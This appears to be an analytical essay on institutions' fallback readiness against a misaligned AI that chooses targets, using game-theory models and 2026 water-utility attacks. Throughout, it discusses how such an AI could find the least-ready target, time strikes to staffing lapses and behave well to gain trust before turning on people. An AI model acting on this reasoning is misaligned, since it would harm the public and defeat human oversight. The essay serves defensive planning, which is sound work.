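# Uneven fallback readiness across institutions and an AI that chooses where to strike

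## Fallback readiness and an AI that chooses where and when to strike

Fallback readiness is how long, and at what level of service, an institution can keep working without the AI or automated systems it normally uses. Hospitals, banks, power companies and tax offices all have some, in different amounts, and each largely decides for itself how much to pay for. People who work on AI safety care about it because a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers and users intended, might one day act against the institutions that depend on it or that it can reach.

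A *strike-choosing AI* is a misaligned AI that picks the time and target of a harmful act (sabotage, withdrawal of service or intrusion). The average readiness of a country's institutions could be a poor guide to the country's safety against such an AI. The relevant quantity is the *effective defence*, the readiness the AI has to overcome. The main disagreement is about which institutions determine it.

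### A water plant without its computers

In a water treatment plant, pumps lift water into tanks and towers, and the plant adds chemicals in proportion to the flow. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the switching. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported an attack on one of them in *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023). The local water authority immediately took the system offline and switched to manual operation, with no known risk to the drinking water.

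Suppose the controllers in a small town's water system stop, or the staff no longer trust them. The town still has water, though perhaps less of it, if an operator knows which valves to open, can start a pump from a wall panel and can measure out the chlorine by hand. But if the last person who did that work has retired, or the new pump has no hand switch, the town has only the water left in its tower.

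Something close to this happened in Minnesota in July 2026, when a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems. According to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), the plant in Braham went offline and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, but continued operating manually. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that Braham's outage lasted nearly two hours. It dates the outage to 13 July, while other reports date the attacks to 26 and 27 July.

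The two cities' readiness is hard to rank on this evidence because the damage also differed. Braham lost its plant's operating controls, while Plymouth had trouble with its links to remote sites. By the end of July officials had named no attacker, and none of these accounts mentions AI. Still, the same campaign stopped Braham's plant but mostly took up staff time in Plymouth.

An owner has to pay in advance for the ability to run a system by hand. That takes spare equipment, manual controls, and trained people, probably more of them than usual, since somebody may have to drive out to each pumping station. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, asks operators to place spare equipment where crews can get at it quickly and to keep tested backups of software and settings offline. Its follow-up, *CI Fortify* (2026),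 which American, British and Canadian agencies helped to write, adds that operators should keep a paper copy of the plan for cutting vital systems off from other networks.

Without drills, an owner may not learn until an emergency that the spare pump doesn't fit. In *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, CISA and three other US agencies tell operators to practise manual operation and routinely test their standby systems. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodic tests of all vital systems, because testing one alone may miss something it depends on.

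This official advice covers both parts of the definition, the length of time and the level of service. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be able to keep critical services running for three months with vital systems cut off from all other networks. CISA's version for American operators gives the period as weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The joint advice of 2026 asks each operator to set a target level of service, such as millions of gallons of water a day, based on the needs of its most important customers.

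Fallback readiness depends on both how much output an institution can maintain without its computers and how long it can maintain it, and an institution can be strong on one and weak on the other. If one plant can manage full output by hand for two days and another can manage half output for three months, which is less ready depends on how long the adversary can keep the computers down.

### Two kinds of strike

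An AI could do harm from inside an institution that relies on it. It might stop working, so that staff no longer get forecasts, filtered alarms or work schedules. Or it might keep working but do the job badly on purpose, which is harder for staff to deal with because the screens can look normal and someone has to decide to stop trusting them.

Nine security agencies from seven countries address this sort of dependence in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails. They ask operators to build in a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for making the switch. The agencies were concerned with malfunctions and tampering by outsiders rather than an AI with its own aims, but a plant needs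 a fallback in all of these cases. They also note that language models are typically used in the business offices, while predictive models are used closer to the pumps. In a water plant set up this way, losing the language model might interrupt billing well before it interrupted the water supply.

An AI could also break in from outside, even if the victim uses no AI. CISA and its partners point out in their advice on manual operation that anyone with ordinary search tools can quickly find control devices on the public internet. The Australian agency, announcing the 2026 advice in *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, lists advanced AI among the things making malicious actors more capable. These warnings are about people who use AI. Applying them to an AI that acts for itself requires assuming that it could reach the internet and run the same tools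 without a person directing it.

Each kind of strike calls for a somewhat different fallback. When an AI inside the plant fails, the staff must work without it, and the older automation will often be enough. If an intruder gets in, the safest response may be to disconnect the control system from every other network, and people then have to take over any automated process that relied on those connections.

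Older automation is a less useful fallback after a break-in, because the intruder may have altered it. Utilities in at least seven US states reported incidents from 27 July 2026 onwards. According to The Hacker News, attackers in these incidents changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers, and operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. A plant that is prepared for its AI to fail can therefore still be unprepared for a break-in, and a town is not safe just because it never bought any AI.

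A *shared supplier* is a company, such as a cloud, software or AI model provider, that many institutions depend on. Shared suppliers make the distinction between an AI inside an institution and one outside it less clear. An AI that broke into a shared supplier could get inside many of its customers, and if the supplier's product is itself the misaligned AI, that AI is already inside them.

### Why fallback bears on takeover

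A more serious fear than a two-hour outage in a small city is that AI systems could permanently take control from people during a widespread failure of automation. Christiano (2019) gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like*. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well because people will then trust it with more. Such systems would make themselves useful for as long as doing so helped them gain influence. Meanwhile, people would hand over more and more of the work, until they "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together.

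From then on, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from its position after a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. Christiano expected the unrecoverable failure to come in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first be impossible. The shock itself could also set off the cascade, in which a few systems fail, their failure makes the disturbance larger, and more systems fail in conditions unlike those of their training.

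This story does not require a single AI with a plan. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he thought any precise picture of the catastrophe was very unlikely to be right. But he said that unaided humans could hardly withstand such a failure without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on fragile machines, and that this effort might be very expensive.

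Fallback readiness is a large part of what that effort would achieve. It might discourage an attack as well as limit the damage. If Christiano is right about the incentives, such systems have a reason to keep behaving well while society can still recover, and each year of maintained readiness delays the point at which they would gain from turning on people.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that readiness can decline without anyone intending it. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that let AI systems decide, so the cautious firms either loosen their oversight or close. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a human skill once they expect a machine to take over the task. A water utility that expects to buy an automated dosing system next year has little reason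 to teach an apprentice to dose by hand this year.

The paper is about a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which it distinguishes from the sudden takeovers that other writers fear. Raymond Douglas, one of its two lead authors, has since connected the two. A critic objected that the pressures the paper describes were more likely to concentrate power, in the hands of some people or of plainly misaligned AIs, than to disempower everybody. Douglas replied that he is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it raises the risk of takeover, much as races between developers do but in a more general way. He granted that the paper hardly works this out and that his co-authors might not agree with everything in his reply. The link is plausible, but nobody in this exchange offers a measurement of it.

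### From the choice of time to the choice of place

Christiano's story is mainly about timing, but an adversary can also choose where to strike, because thousands of separate owners hold a country's fallback capacity. Each town has its own plant, budget and retirements, and small utilities typically lack dedicated security staff, according to analysts at the security firm Tenable in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). Readiness therefore varies from place to place as well as from month to month. If one national body held all the capacity, timing might be nearly all that mattered, and the adversary would wait until that body was short of staff or busy with a flood. With enough separate owners, some plant is in that position at any given time, and the adversary can look for it instead of waiting.

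How much uneven readiness helps the adversary depends on how well it can tell which institutions are unprepared. It can find exposed controllers with an internet search. Learning whether the night operator in a particular town can run the plant by hand is harder, because that can't be looked up directly, but an AI that draws up the plant's rosters and training records could make a fair guess.

Because the AI chooses where to strike, each owner's readiness also affects the others. *Deflection* is the shift of an attack from a better-prepared target to a worse-prepared one, so a town that trains its staff may be shifting the attack to another town. *Spread* is harm passing from a failed institution to others through customers, suppliers, networks or overloaded neighbours, as when a dialysis clinic has to close because the water is off. An owner who considers only its own customers will leave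 out both effects.

### How separate efforts add up

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to explain three ways that safety can depend on many people's work. The wall's strength may depend on the sum of all the builders' work. If its height varies and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, only the least effort matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest counts. In the case of fallback, a common store of spare pumps works like the sum. A clean replacement for faulty software that everybody uses depends on the highest effort, since only one team needs to write it.

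Under the *weakest-link rule*, the outcome for everyone depends on the lowest level of effort among the members. Many real systems are more robust and follow something closer to a *threshold rule*, failing only when at least a given number of members fail together.

To predict what the owners will actually do, we can look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no member gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable but may still be a bad outcome. Take two towns under the weakest-link rule. If one drills its staff once a year, the other gains nothing by drilling every month, because only the lower frequency counts. Both drilling yearly can be an equilibrium, as can neither drilling at all, or both drilling monthly if each thinks the result is worth the expense. Varian thinks the best of these is the most likely, because both towns prefer it. Under the sum rule,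 the town with the most to gain for its money does all the work, and the other benefits without contributing.

Varian had teams of programmers and system administrators in mind. Applying the weakest-link rule to institutions facing an AI that chooses where to strike requires assuming that the AI can find and reach the least-ready institution, and that everyone suffers when that institution falls. The wall analogy includes the second assumption, because an army that gets over the wall at one point is inside the whole city. But that assumption can fail for institutions, as it did when Braham's plant went offline and Plymouth still had water.

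Governments and owners have two obvious ways to help the least ready institutions. A *minimum standard* is a level of readiness that every covered institution must reach. *Mutual aid* is an agreement to send staff, equipment or money to a member in trouble. Aid may be harder to provide in a wide attack, since the Australian Signals Directorate expects operators in a crisis to compete for the same vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident responders.

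How much either remedy is worth depends on what a strike-choosing AI would attack, and there are three main views:

- The AI would go for the least-ready institution it could find, so that institution's readiness is the effective defence of all the others.
- The AI would go where a failure did the most damage or won it the most control, even if that target, a shared supplier for instance, was better prepared than most.
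- Society can absorb the failure of any single institution, so the AI would have to bring down many together or count on the harm to spread.

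## The case that the least-ready institution sets the defence

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) introduced the weakest-link rule for public goods, which people share whether or not they helped pay for them. Hirshleifer's best-known example is a low-lying island called Anarchia. As Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each islander builds the dike along their own stretch of shore, and the whole island floods once the sea rises above the lowest dike.

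An attacker with limited resources can't strike every institution at once. If it struck one at random, the risk would depend on how many institutions had inadequate fallbacks, and improving any of those would help. An AI that could choose its target would always choose the least-ready institution, and work on the others would be wasted. Choosing the target therefore lets a small attack hit the weakest institution as reliably as an attack on all of them would.

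The AI's ability to choose its target explains why an attack starts at the least-ready institution. The harm then reaches the other institutions because nothing between them stops it from spreading. The case for this view needs both claims, and the second is easier to dispute.

### Five utilities and a seven-day outage

Suppose that five utilities can run by hand for 30, 20, 14, 9 and 2 days, an average of 15, and that something disables the control computers at one of them for a week. If the cause is an ordinary breakdown, equally likely at any of them, the outage outlasts the utility's fallback one time in five. If the cause is an AI that knows the five numbers and chooses where to strike, it picks the two-day utility and succeeds every time.

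| Length of outage at one utility | Chance of outlasting fallback, utility picked at random | Same, utility picked by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 20% | 100% |
| 12 days | 40% | 100% |
| 17 days | 60% | 100% |
| 25 days | 80% | 100% |
| 35 days | 100% | 100% |

The group's effective defence is two days, and the average of 15 days is almost no guide to it. Being able to choose a target helps an adversary most when it can only cause short outages. An AI that could keep any utility's computers down for five weeks would defeat all of them, so it would gain nothing by looking for the weakest one.

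The example also shows where money would help. Ten more days of readiness at the best utility would raise the average to 17 but leave the AI's best target unchanged. Six more days at the worst would raise the average only to 16.2, but every utility could then withstand a seven-day outage. Once the worst utility passes nine days, improving it further gains nothing, because the AI's best target is then the nine-day utility.

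### Choosing the day as well

Readiness also changes from day to day. The one operator who knows the manual valves goes on leave, or the spare pump is away for repair. If each of 20 institutions is unready on 5% of days, independently of the others, then all 20 are ready on 0.95^20, or about 36%, of days, and at least one is unready on the other 64%.

Twenty institutions could each honestly report being ready 95% of the time. If lapses were independent across institutions and from day to day, an AI that needed one particular institution to lapse would wait 20 days on average. An AI that could strike whichever lapsed first would wait less than two.

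Real lapses aren't independent. Holidays, flu and heatwaves take staff away from many places at once, and a shared supplier's faulty update could disable many backups on the same morning. If all 20 institutions lapsed on the same days, the AI would find an unready institution on only 5% of days, but on those days all 20 would be unready. Conversely, if a regional training scheme took crews away from one plant at a time, so that no two lapses coincided, one of the 20 would be unready every day.

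Lapses also persist. A utility that can't fill a vacancy may be unready all year while its neighbours are hardly ever unready. The average across 20 institutions could still be 5%, but there would be an opening every day, always in the same place. The 64% figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly small lapses add up, since the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 100% depending on how much the lapses overlap. Which pattern is worst depends on how many institutions the AI needs to bring down. Lapses that coincide leave openings on fewer days, but they suit an adversary that wants many failures at once.

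### Why the lowest point might stay low

Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful that people who know the lowest dike determines everyone's protection will raise it. Under the weakest-link rule, a member that slacks off lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it can't free-ride on the others. He found that groups fall short by much less under this rule than when contributions add up. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

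Varian's model shows when that hope fails. Each member *i* chooses an effort x_i, which costs c_i per unit, and receives a value v_i if the system works. The system works with probability P, which rises with the smallest effort in the group, though by less and less as effort grows. The member's expected payoff is:

P(min x) · v_i − c_i · x_i

If the other members' efforts are fixed, a member gains nothing by going above the lowest of them, as with the two towns and their drills. Below that level the member's own effort is the minimum, so another unit is worth adding as long as the gain, v_i · P′(x), exceeds the price, c_i. Each member will therefore match the lowest of the others only up to a ceiling, the effort at which v_i · P′(x) = c_i.

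Any common level of effort between zero and the lowest ceiling is an equilibrium. The member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, v_i / c_i, has the lowest ceiling and so sets the best equilibrium the group can reach, though the group could get stuck at a worse one. Varian shows that only the best equilibrium survives if members choose in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones did. Whether real groups reach it is a question for experiments.

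Let every member value success at 1, and let the probability of success be P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). The slope of this curve is e^(−x), which is also the probability of failure, so each member stops when the probability of failure has fallen to its own cost. If four members have costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the first three would each like to bring the probability of failure down to 0.1. But the fourth stops at 0.5, and the others gain nothing by going on without it, so the system fails half the time even in the best equilibrium.

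A planner maximizing the members' total payoff would require more effort than the equilibrium. One more unit of effort from all four members costs 0.8 and brings a total benefit of 4e^(−x), so the planner stops when the failure probability, e^(−x), falls to 0.2, the average of the four costs. Compared with the equilibrium, each of the three low-cost members would be better off by about 0.21 and the fourth worse off by about 0.16. The fourth would refuse the extra effort unless somebody paid it or forced it, for instance through the negligence rule that Varian recommends.

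If all four members instead have a cost of 0.2, the average is unchanged and the planner still wants a failure probability of 0.2, but now each member wants that too. The best equilibrium then matches the optimum, and Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical members, so the shortfall comes from the differences between members.

The expensive member may well be a small utility. A town with 800 customers has to split the price of a spare pump and a standby operator among them. Only the ratio of cost to stake matters, so an institution that would lose little from a failure, perhaps because most of the damage would fall on other people, will also stop investing early.

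Larger groups do worse in this model because they are more likely to include a high-cost member. If one institution in ten has a cost of 0.5 and the rest have 0.1, a group of four has a 34% chance of including at least one high-cost member, and a group of 20 has an 88% chance. The average cost is about 0.14 in both cases, and so is the failure probability that a planner would typically aim for.

Varian models an attacker separately from this part of his paper, in a contest between one attacker and one defender where the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender has a lower cost-to-stake ratio than the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. Otherwise, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. If we treat the four members as four separate contests, an attacker with a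 cost-to-stake ratio of 0.3 would leave the three low-cost members alone and attack the fourth. This deflection happens without any member wanting to harm another.

### A defender who has to hold everything

Separate ownership may be only part of the problem. A single government with one budget would escape Varian's trap by paying for the expensive member, but it would still be at a disadvantage if the adversary needed to win only once.

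After the IRA bombed Margaret Thatcher's Brighton hotel in the 1980s and failed to kill her, it issued a statement that included the line "We only have to be lucky once." *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) quotes this line and argues that voters often judge a government by whether it stops every attack, so one successful attack can count as a failure of the whole defence even when the targets have no physical connection. Chowdhury et al. (2016) place intelligence agencies in the same position, because an agency loses if any attack succeeds.

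*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a game in which the defender has to hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero, even if defending each front is easier than attacking it. Sometimes the defender's best choice is to surrender without committing any resources.

In the basic version of the model, each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total effort there. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives the formulas and proves that the equilibrium is unique. Suppose the defender values success at 200 and the attacker values it at 40. The defender then outspends the attacker five to one on every front and wins each with probability 5/6. But the defender has to win them all, which happens 48% of the time with four fronts and 33% with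 six. With six fronts, the defence costs as much as the defender can expect to gain from it.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, model a conflict in which the side that commits more resources to a target always wins it. If losing any one target means the defence fails, the defender can expect to gain only if it values success more than *n* times as much as the attacker does, where *n* is the number of targets. A government defending a thousand utilities would have to value success more than a thousand times as much as the attacker does.

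In this model, halving an attacker's costs has the same effect on its behaviour as doubling the value it places on success. If AI made attacks far cheaper without a matching fall in the cost of defence, a defender that had been comfortably ahead could have nothing to gain from defending.

The attacker in this game strikes at most one target. In one of the equilibria Kovenock and Roberson construct, the defender's effort rises and falls together across all the targets. If the attacker's larger strike fails there, a smaller one elsewhere would have failed too, so the money spent on a second strike is wasted. In every equilibrium, the defender covers either all of the targets or none, with amounts the attacker can't predict.

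This result supports the view less than it first appears to. It shows that an attacker who needs only one success has a large advantage, but the game has no least-ready institution, because the defender spreads its effort so that no target is predictably weaker than another, and the attacker picks one at random. The weakest target attracts the attack only if the defences are in place before the attacker chooses and the attacker can see them.

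Kovenock and Roberson describe several other models in which the attacker sees the defence before striking. In one, the attacker looks over the network and then destroys points that the defender left unprotected. Kovenock and Roberson prefer their own model for cases such as border patrols, where a defender can conceal its resources or move them at random. Arce and colleagues think it "rather implausible" in such cases that an attacker could wait and respond to a known defence.

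Fallback readiness looks more like the models in which the attacker moves second. A utility can't train a night operator on Monday and move that skill to another town on Tuesday, and nobody can move skills between thousands of separate owners. Readiness that changes slowly isn't necessarily visible, but an adversary has plenty of time to find out about it. A defender would also like to protect the most vulnerable sites first, but doing so visibly can reveal them to the attacker. Kovenock and Roberson point to work by Powell on this problem, in which the defender knows which sites are vulnerable and the attacker doesn't.

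### What people do when one success is enough

Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions of the game on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, an attacker and a defender secretly divided tokens among four targets. Both lost the tokens they spent, whoever won. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four targets, and the attacker earned either 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Half the sessions used the lottery rule and half the auction rule. Each student played 40 rounds against randomly drawn opponents, took both roles, and earned about $25 on average.

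| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker hit one box or none | Attacker hit all four | Defender covered all four | Attacker won (theory in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, 40 | 89% | 6% | 87% | 33% (40%) |
| Auction, 80 | 81% | 12% | 62% | 68% (69%) |
| Lottery, 40 | 54% | 24% | 92% | 51% (52%) |
| Lottery, 80 | 51% | 32% | 84% | 68% (74%) |

Under the auction rule, the students behaved much as the theory predicts. Under the lottery rule, attackers should have spread their tokens over all four boxes, because the first few tokens on any box add the most to the chance of winning it. More than half the time, they put tokens on only one box or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on a single target when one success is enough.

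Attacking only one box seems to have lowered attackers' earnings. Kovenock and colleagues removed the attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount, then matched the remaining attackers' choices against those of randomly drawn defenders. With a prize of 40, attacks on a single box earned 3.8 tokens on average and attacks on all four earned 6.7. In the full sample the difference was close to zero, partly because the heaviest spenders often attacked all four boxes.

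The experiment is good evidence that a defender is at a disadvantage when it must hold every target. Doubling the attacker's prize raised the attacker's chance of winning under both rules. The experiment is much weaker evidence about which institution an AI would choose, because all four boxes were alike and there was no weak one to find. Concentrating on one box under the lottery rule was also a human shortcut, which an AI that worked out the odds might not take. If luck matters a lot in attacks on real institutions, the same theory predicts that a capable attacker would strike all of them at once.

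Clark and Konrad's attacker, however, has to move on all fronts simultaneously. *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012) removes that restriction. (Colonel Blotto games are about dividing forces among battlefields.) Given the choice, the attacker prefers to attack in sequence, probably because it can stop after an early win and save the rest of its resources. In the accompanying experiment, attackers who had to move simultaneously still put everything into one battlefield 30% of the time. A patient AI that could try one institution after another wouldn't need to know in advance which was the weakest.

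### Building a wall inside the island

Brooks objected that someone on Hirshleifer's island who doesn't trust the neighbours can build a dike around their own land. This objection applies to much of this reasoning.

Brooks imagines a square island with two owners, one holding the western half and the other the eastern. A dike's cost is proportional to its length, and each owner's shoreline is as long as two sides of the square. The western owner can add a third side down the middle of the island and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. This costs half as much again as a dike along the shore alone, but it may be worth it to someone who cares a lot about floods. Brooks finds that when the neighbour wants very little protection, letting each owner decide can even produce a better overall result than a shared dike of a single height.

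He finds similar gaps in other textbook examples. Wartime convoys did not always keep to the speed of their slowest ship, because they left ships with engine trouble behind. The *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on speed. During the First World War an army could lose part of a front without the rest collapsing.

A utility might protect itself with a generator, its own stock of chemicals and the ability to disconnect from other organisations' networks. It may then not matter much how badly a neighbouring town has prepared. Braham and Plymouth seem to have been independent in this way, since one's plant stopped while the other city kept its water.

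Brooks himself gives part of the reply, which is that private walls cost more in total. If the western owner builds all three sides and the neighbour uses the middle one, together they pay for five sides when a shared dike needs four. Without coordination, they could pay for six. He also accepts that once people rely on a common dike, its lowest point determines how well they are protected. Institutions that struggle to pay for their share of a common defence would struggle even more to build a private one, so a country that relied on private walls would probably have larger differences in readiness.

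Some connections between institutions are also hard to secure. Airlines transfer luggage to one another, so a bag that gets through the weakest check can end up on any airline's plane. Arce and colleagues repeat an example from Heal and Kunreuther, who trace the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie to a bag first screened in Malta. An airline could protect itself by screening every transferred bag again, but this would duplicate the work. A hospital can store water in case the town's plant fails, but only a limited amount.

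Inner walls also don't protect anyone left outside them. If four of the five utilities isolate themselves completely, the AI can still defeat the two-day utility. The other four may not care, but a government that promised to keep everyone's water running has still failed. For that government, the weakest-link rule holds even though no harm has spread. So I think Brooks's objection is strong against the claim that everyone is only as safe as the least-ready institution, but it does little to refute the claim that the lowest readiness determines whether somebody gets hurt.

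### What the view has to assume

The AI has to know which institution is the least ready. If it identified the two-day utility correctly half the time, a seven-day outage would work half the time, still far more often than the one time in five it would work if the AI chose at random. The AI could also try the five utilities in random order, and it would reach the two-day one on the third attempt on average. Poor information therefore protects the group mainly when a failed attempt leaves the AI worse off, for instance by alerting the other utilities or exposing the AI to the people who could shut it down.

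The targets also have to take about the same effort to attack. Suppose the two-day utility is a small, old plant with few computers and no remote connections, and each day of outage there takes the AI ten times as much effort as a day at the nine-day utility. Outlasting the small plant takes three days at ten units each, or 30 units, while outlasting the other takes ten days at one unit each, or ten units. The AI would attack the nine-day utility, and the effective defence would depend on both readiness and difficulty of access. Such cases may be common, since a plant that never automated much has less for an AI to disable.

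Finally, the argument holds only if one success is enough for the AI. If it needed three of the five utilities to fail together, it would have to outlast the third-weakest, and the effective defence would rise from two days to 14, almost the same as the average. The terrorism models can assume that one success is enough because a single attack can reach the audience the attackers want to influence. An AI seeking control would gain less from stopping the pumps at a small town's water plant, even if it could do so easily.

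## The case that an adversary picks the most consequential target

Suppose the utility with two days of fallback in the earlier example serves 5,000 people and the one with 14 days serves 2 million. An outage at the larger utility harms 400 times as many people, so an AI trying to do a lot of damage has a reason to attack it even though it is a harder target.

The AI's best target depends on how long it can keep a plant's computers down. If we set aside the other three utilities and count harm in person-days without water after the fallback runs out, an outage of T days causes 5,000 × (T − 2) person-days of harm at the small utility and, once T is above 14, 2,000,000 × (T − 14) at the large one. The large utility becomes the better target at about 14.03 days, less than an hour after its fallback runs out. A 15-day outage causes 2 million person-days of harm there, compared with 65,000 at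 the small utility.

The least-ready utility is the natural target for an AI that can cause only short outages. Six more days of fallback there wouldn't change which utility an AI that can cause a 15-day outage would target. Six more days at the large utility would protect 2 million people from any outage of up to 20 days.

Population is only a stand-in for what the AI values. An AI seeking control might care more about a telephone exchange or a data centre than about any waterworks. The argument requires only that the AI values some targets much more than others, and that these differences outweigh differences in how hard the targets are to attack.

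### Lowering the attacker's best payoff

Economists and political scientists studied this kind of adversary in the years after the September 2001 attacks. In the usual model, a government divides its defences among several sites, and an attacker observes those defences and strikes one site. The attacker's expected gain from a site is the site's value to it multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. Human attackers do seem to compare targets this way. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack*, cite Enders and Sandler's finding that terrorists moved from hijackings to kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors.

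*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) showed that a defender with a fixed budget should divide it to make the attacker's best available payoff as small as possible. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) proved that this holds even if the attacker and the defender value the sites differently.

Suppose three sites are worth 80, 40 and 5 to an attacker. An attack on an undefended site always succeeds, and each unit of defence halves the chance of success. A defender with five units should spend the first on the most valuable site, which lowers the attacker's expected gain there to 40, the same as at the middle site. It should then split the other four evenly between those two sites, which lowers the expected gain at each to 10.

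| Site's value to the attacker | Defence, split evenly | Attacker's expected gain | Defence, Powell's rule | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.67 units | 25.2 | 3 units | 10 |
| 40 | 1.67 units | 12.6 | 2 units | 10 |
| 5 | 1.67 units | 1.6 | none | 5 |

An attack on the smallest site would be certain to succeed, but the attacker chooses another target because it can expect to gain twice as much there. The smallest site should get none of the budget until the budget exceeds seven units. Splitting the budget evenly makes every site equally hard to attack, but it lets the attacker expect to gain two and a half times as much as it would under Powell's rule.

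Some unevenness in readiness is efficient. If a survey found that a country's smallest utilities were its least prepared, that alone wouldn't show that anybody had made a mistake. It would be much more worrying to find a poorly prepared utility serving 2 million people, even if it was better prepared than most small ones.

The rule also differs from how officials often set priorities. *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), an earlier paper by Powell, criticised the US Department of Homeland Security for failing to treat terrorists as fully strategic when it allocated money by risk. A risk score that treats the likelihood of attack at each site as fixed goes out of date as soon as the money is spent, because the attacker shifts to other targets.

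Fallback readiness also helps when there is no attacker. One case in Powell's 2007 paper covers threats that are partly strategic and partly natural, such as bioterrorism and ordinary outbreaks of disease. A town's hand-operated pumps would similarly help in a storm or an ordinary breakdown. The smallest site in the table may therefore still deserve some money to prepare for storms, even though it should get none for resisting the attacker.

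### Keeping a small target attractive

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who doesn't know how much the attacker values each site, and an attacker who can see the defences. In this model, the defender should sometimes leave a site undefended, and should sometimes prefer a site to be more vulnerable even when making it safer would cost nothing.

This odd result comes from deflection. Suppose a government would lose 100 if a city's plant failed and 10 if a town's did. An attack on the city's plant succeeds half the time, and the government can't lower that rate. An attack on the town's plant succeeds one time in ten. The government thinks the attacker either values the two plants equally or values the town's four times as much, perhaps because that plant supplies a military base, and it considers these two possibilities equally likely.

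Both kinds of attacker currently prefer the city, and the expected loss is 50. If the government let the chance of a successful attack on the town rise to one in five, an attacker that cared about the base would switch to the town, where the expected loss is 2. The government's overall expected loss would fall to 26. Bier (2005) describes the town as originally "too secure" in *Choosing What to Protect*, a draft that summarises her work with Oliveros and Samuelson.

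Few governments would defend such a policy in public. Bier describes a milder version of this conflict. A US formula guaranteed each state 0.75% of certain federal preparedness grants regardless of its risk, and an official in a rural county of Washington state complained of receiving equipment that should have gone to Seattle. Officials of small states answered that their citizens had a right to the same protection as anyone else. If the aim is to minimise total harm, the rural official was right. A government that has promised every town a working water supply has a different aim, and modelling the attacker cannot determine which aim a government should adopt.

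The advice also assumes that one defender controls all the sites. When each site has its own owner, Bier finds that owners may spend too much, since each benefits from pushing the attack onto a neighbour even though society gains nothing. In Varian's weakest-link model, owners spend too little. The results differ because an owner's effort mainly diverts harm in Bier's model but helps protect everybody in Varian's.

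### One strike or many

The case for leaving small sites unprotected depends heavily on the attacker striking only once. Bier assumes that a single attack would use up the attacker's resources or lead to its discovery. With *N* identical sites, each then has a 1/*N* chance of being the target, and as *N* grows a central defender does best to protect none of them. Her example is a country with one large water system in its capital and many small ones elsewhere. An attacker that is indifferent between the large system and a small one is still unlikely to pick any particular small one, so small systems are fairly safe because there are so many of them.

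The attackers in Minnesota hit more than 30 community water systems in one campaign. Being one of many possible targets is much less protection against an adversary like that. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* finds that an attacker with a larger budget concentrates less on the most valuable target and spreads its effort over more of them. It also finds that a defender who wrongly expects a single strike suffers higher losses. The same model supports Powell's priorities for a defender with a small budget, who should put a larger share of it into the most valuable target.

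A misaligned AI could lose far more by being discovered than a criminal gang would. In Christiano's account, an influence-seeking system behaves well because people then trust it with more. An AI that people could still shut down would risk losing all of that trust and influence by attacking a town of only 5,000.

Bier includes a cost of this kind in a later version of the model, where the attacker strikes only if its expected gain exceeds what it gives up by attacking. If that cost is 7 in the three-site example, the smallest site, worth 5, is safe without any defence. About one more unit of defence, divided between the two larger sites, would reduce the attacker's expected gain from each to 7, so it would not strike. Bier also finds that raising the attacker's cost makes defence more worthwhile at first, because defence can then deter an attack completely, but less worthwhile when the cost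 is very high, because an attack is then so unlikely that defences would seldom be used.

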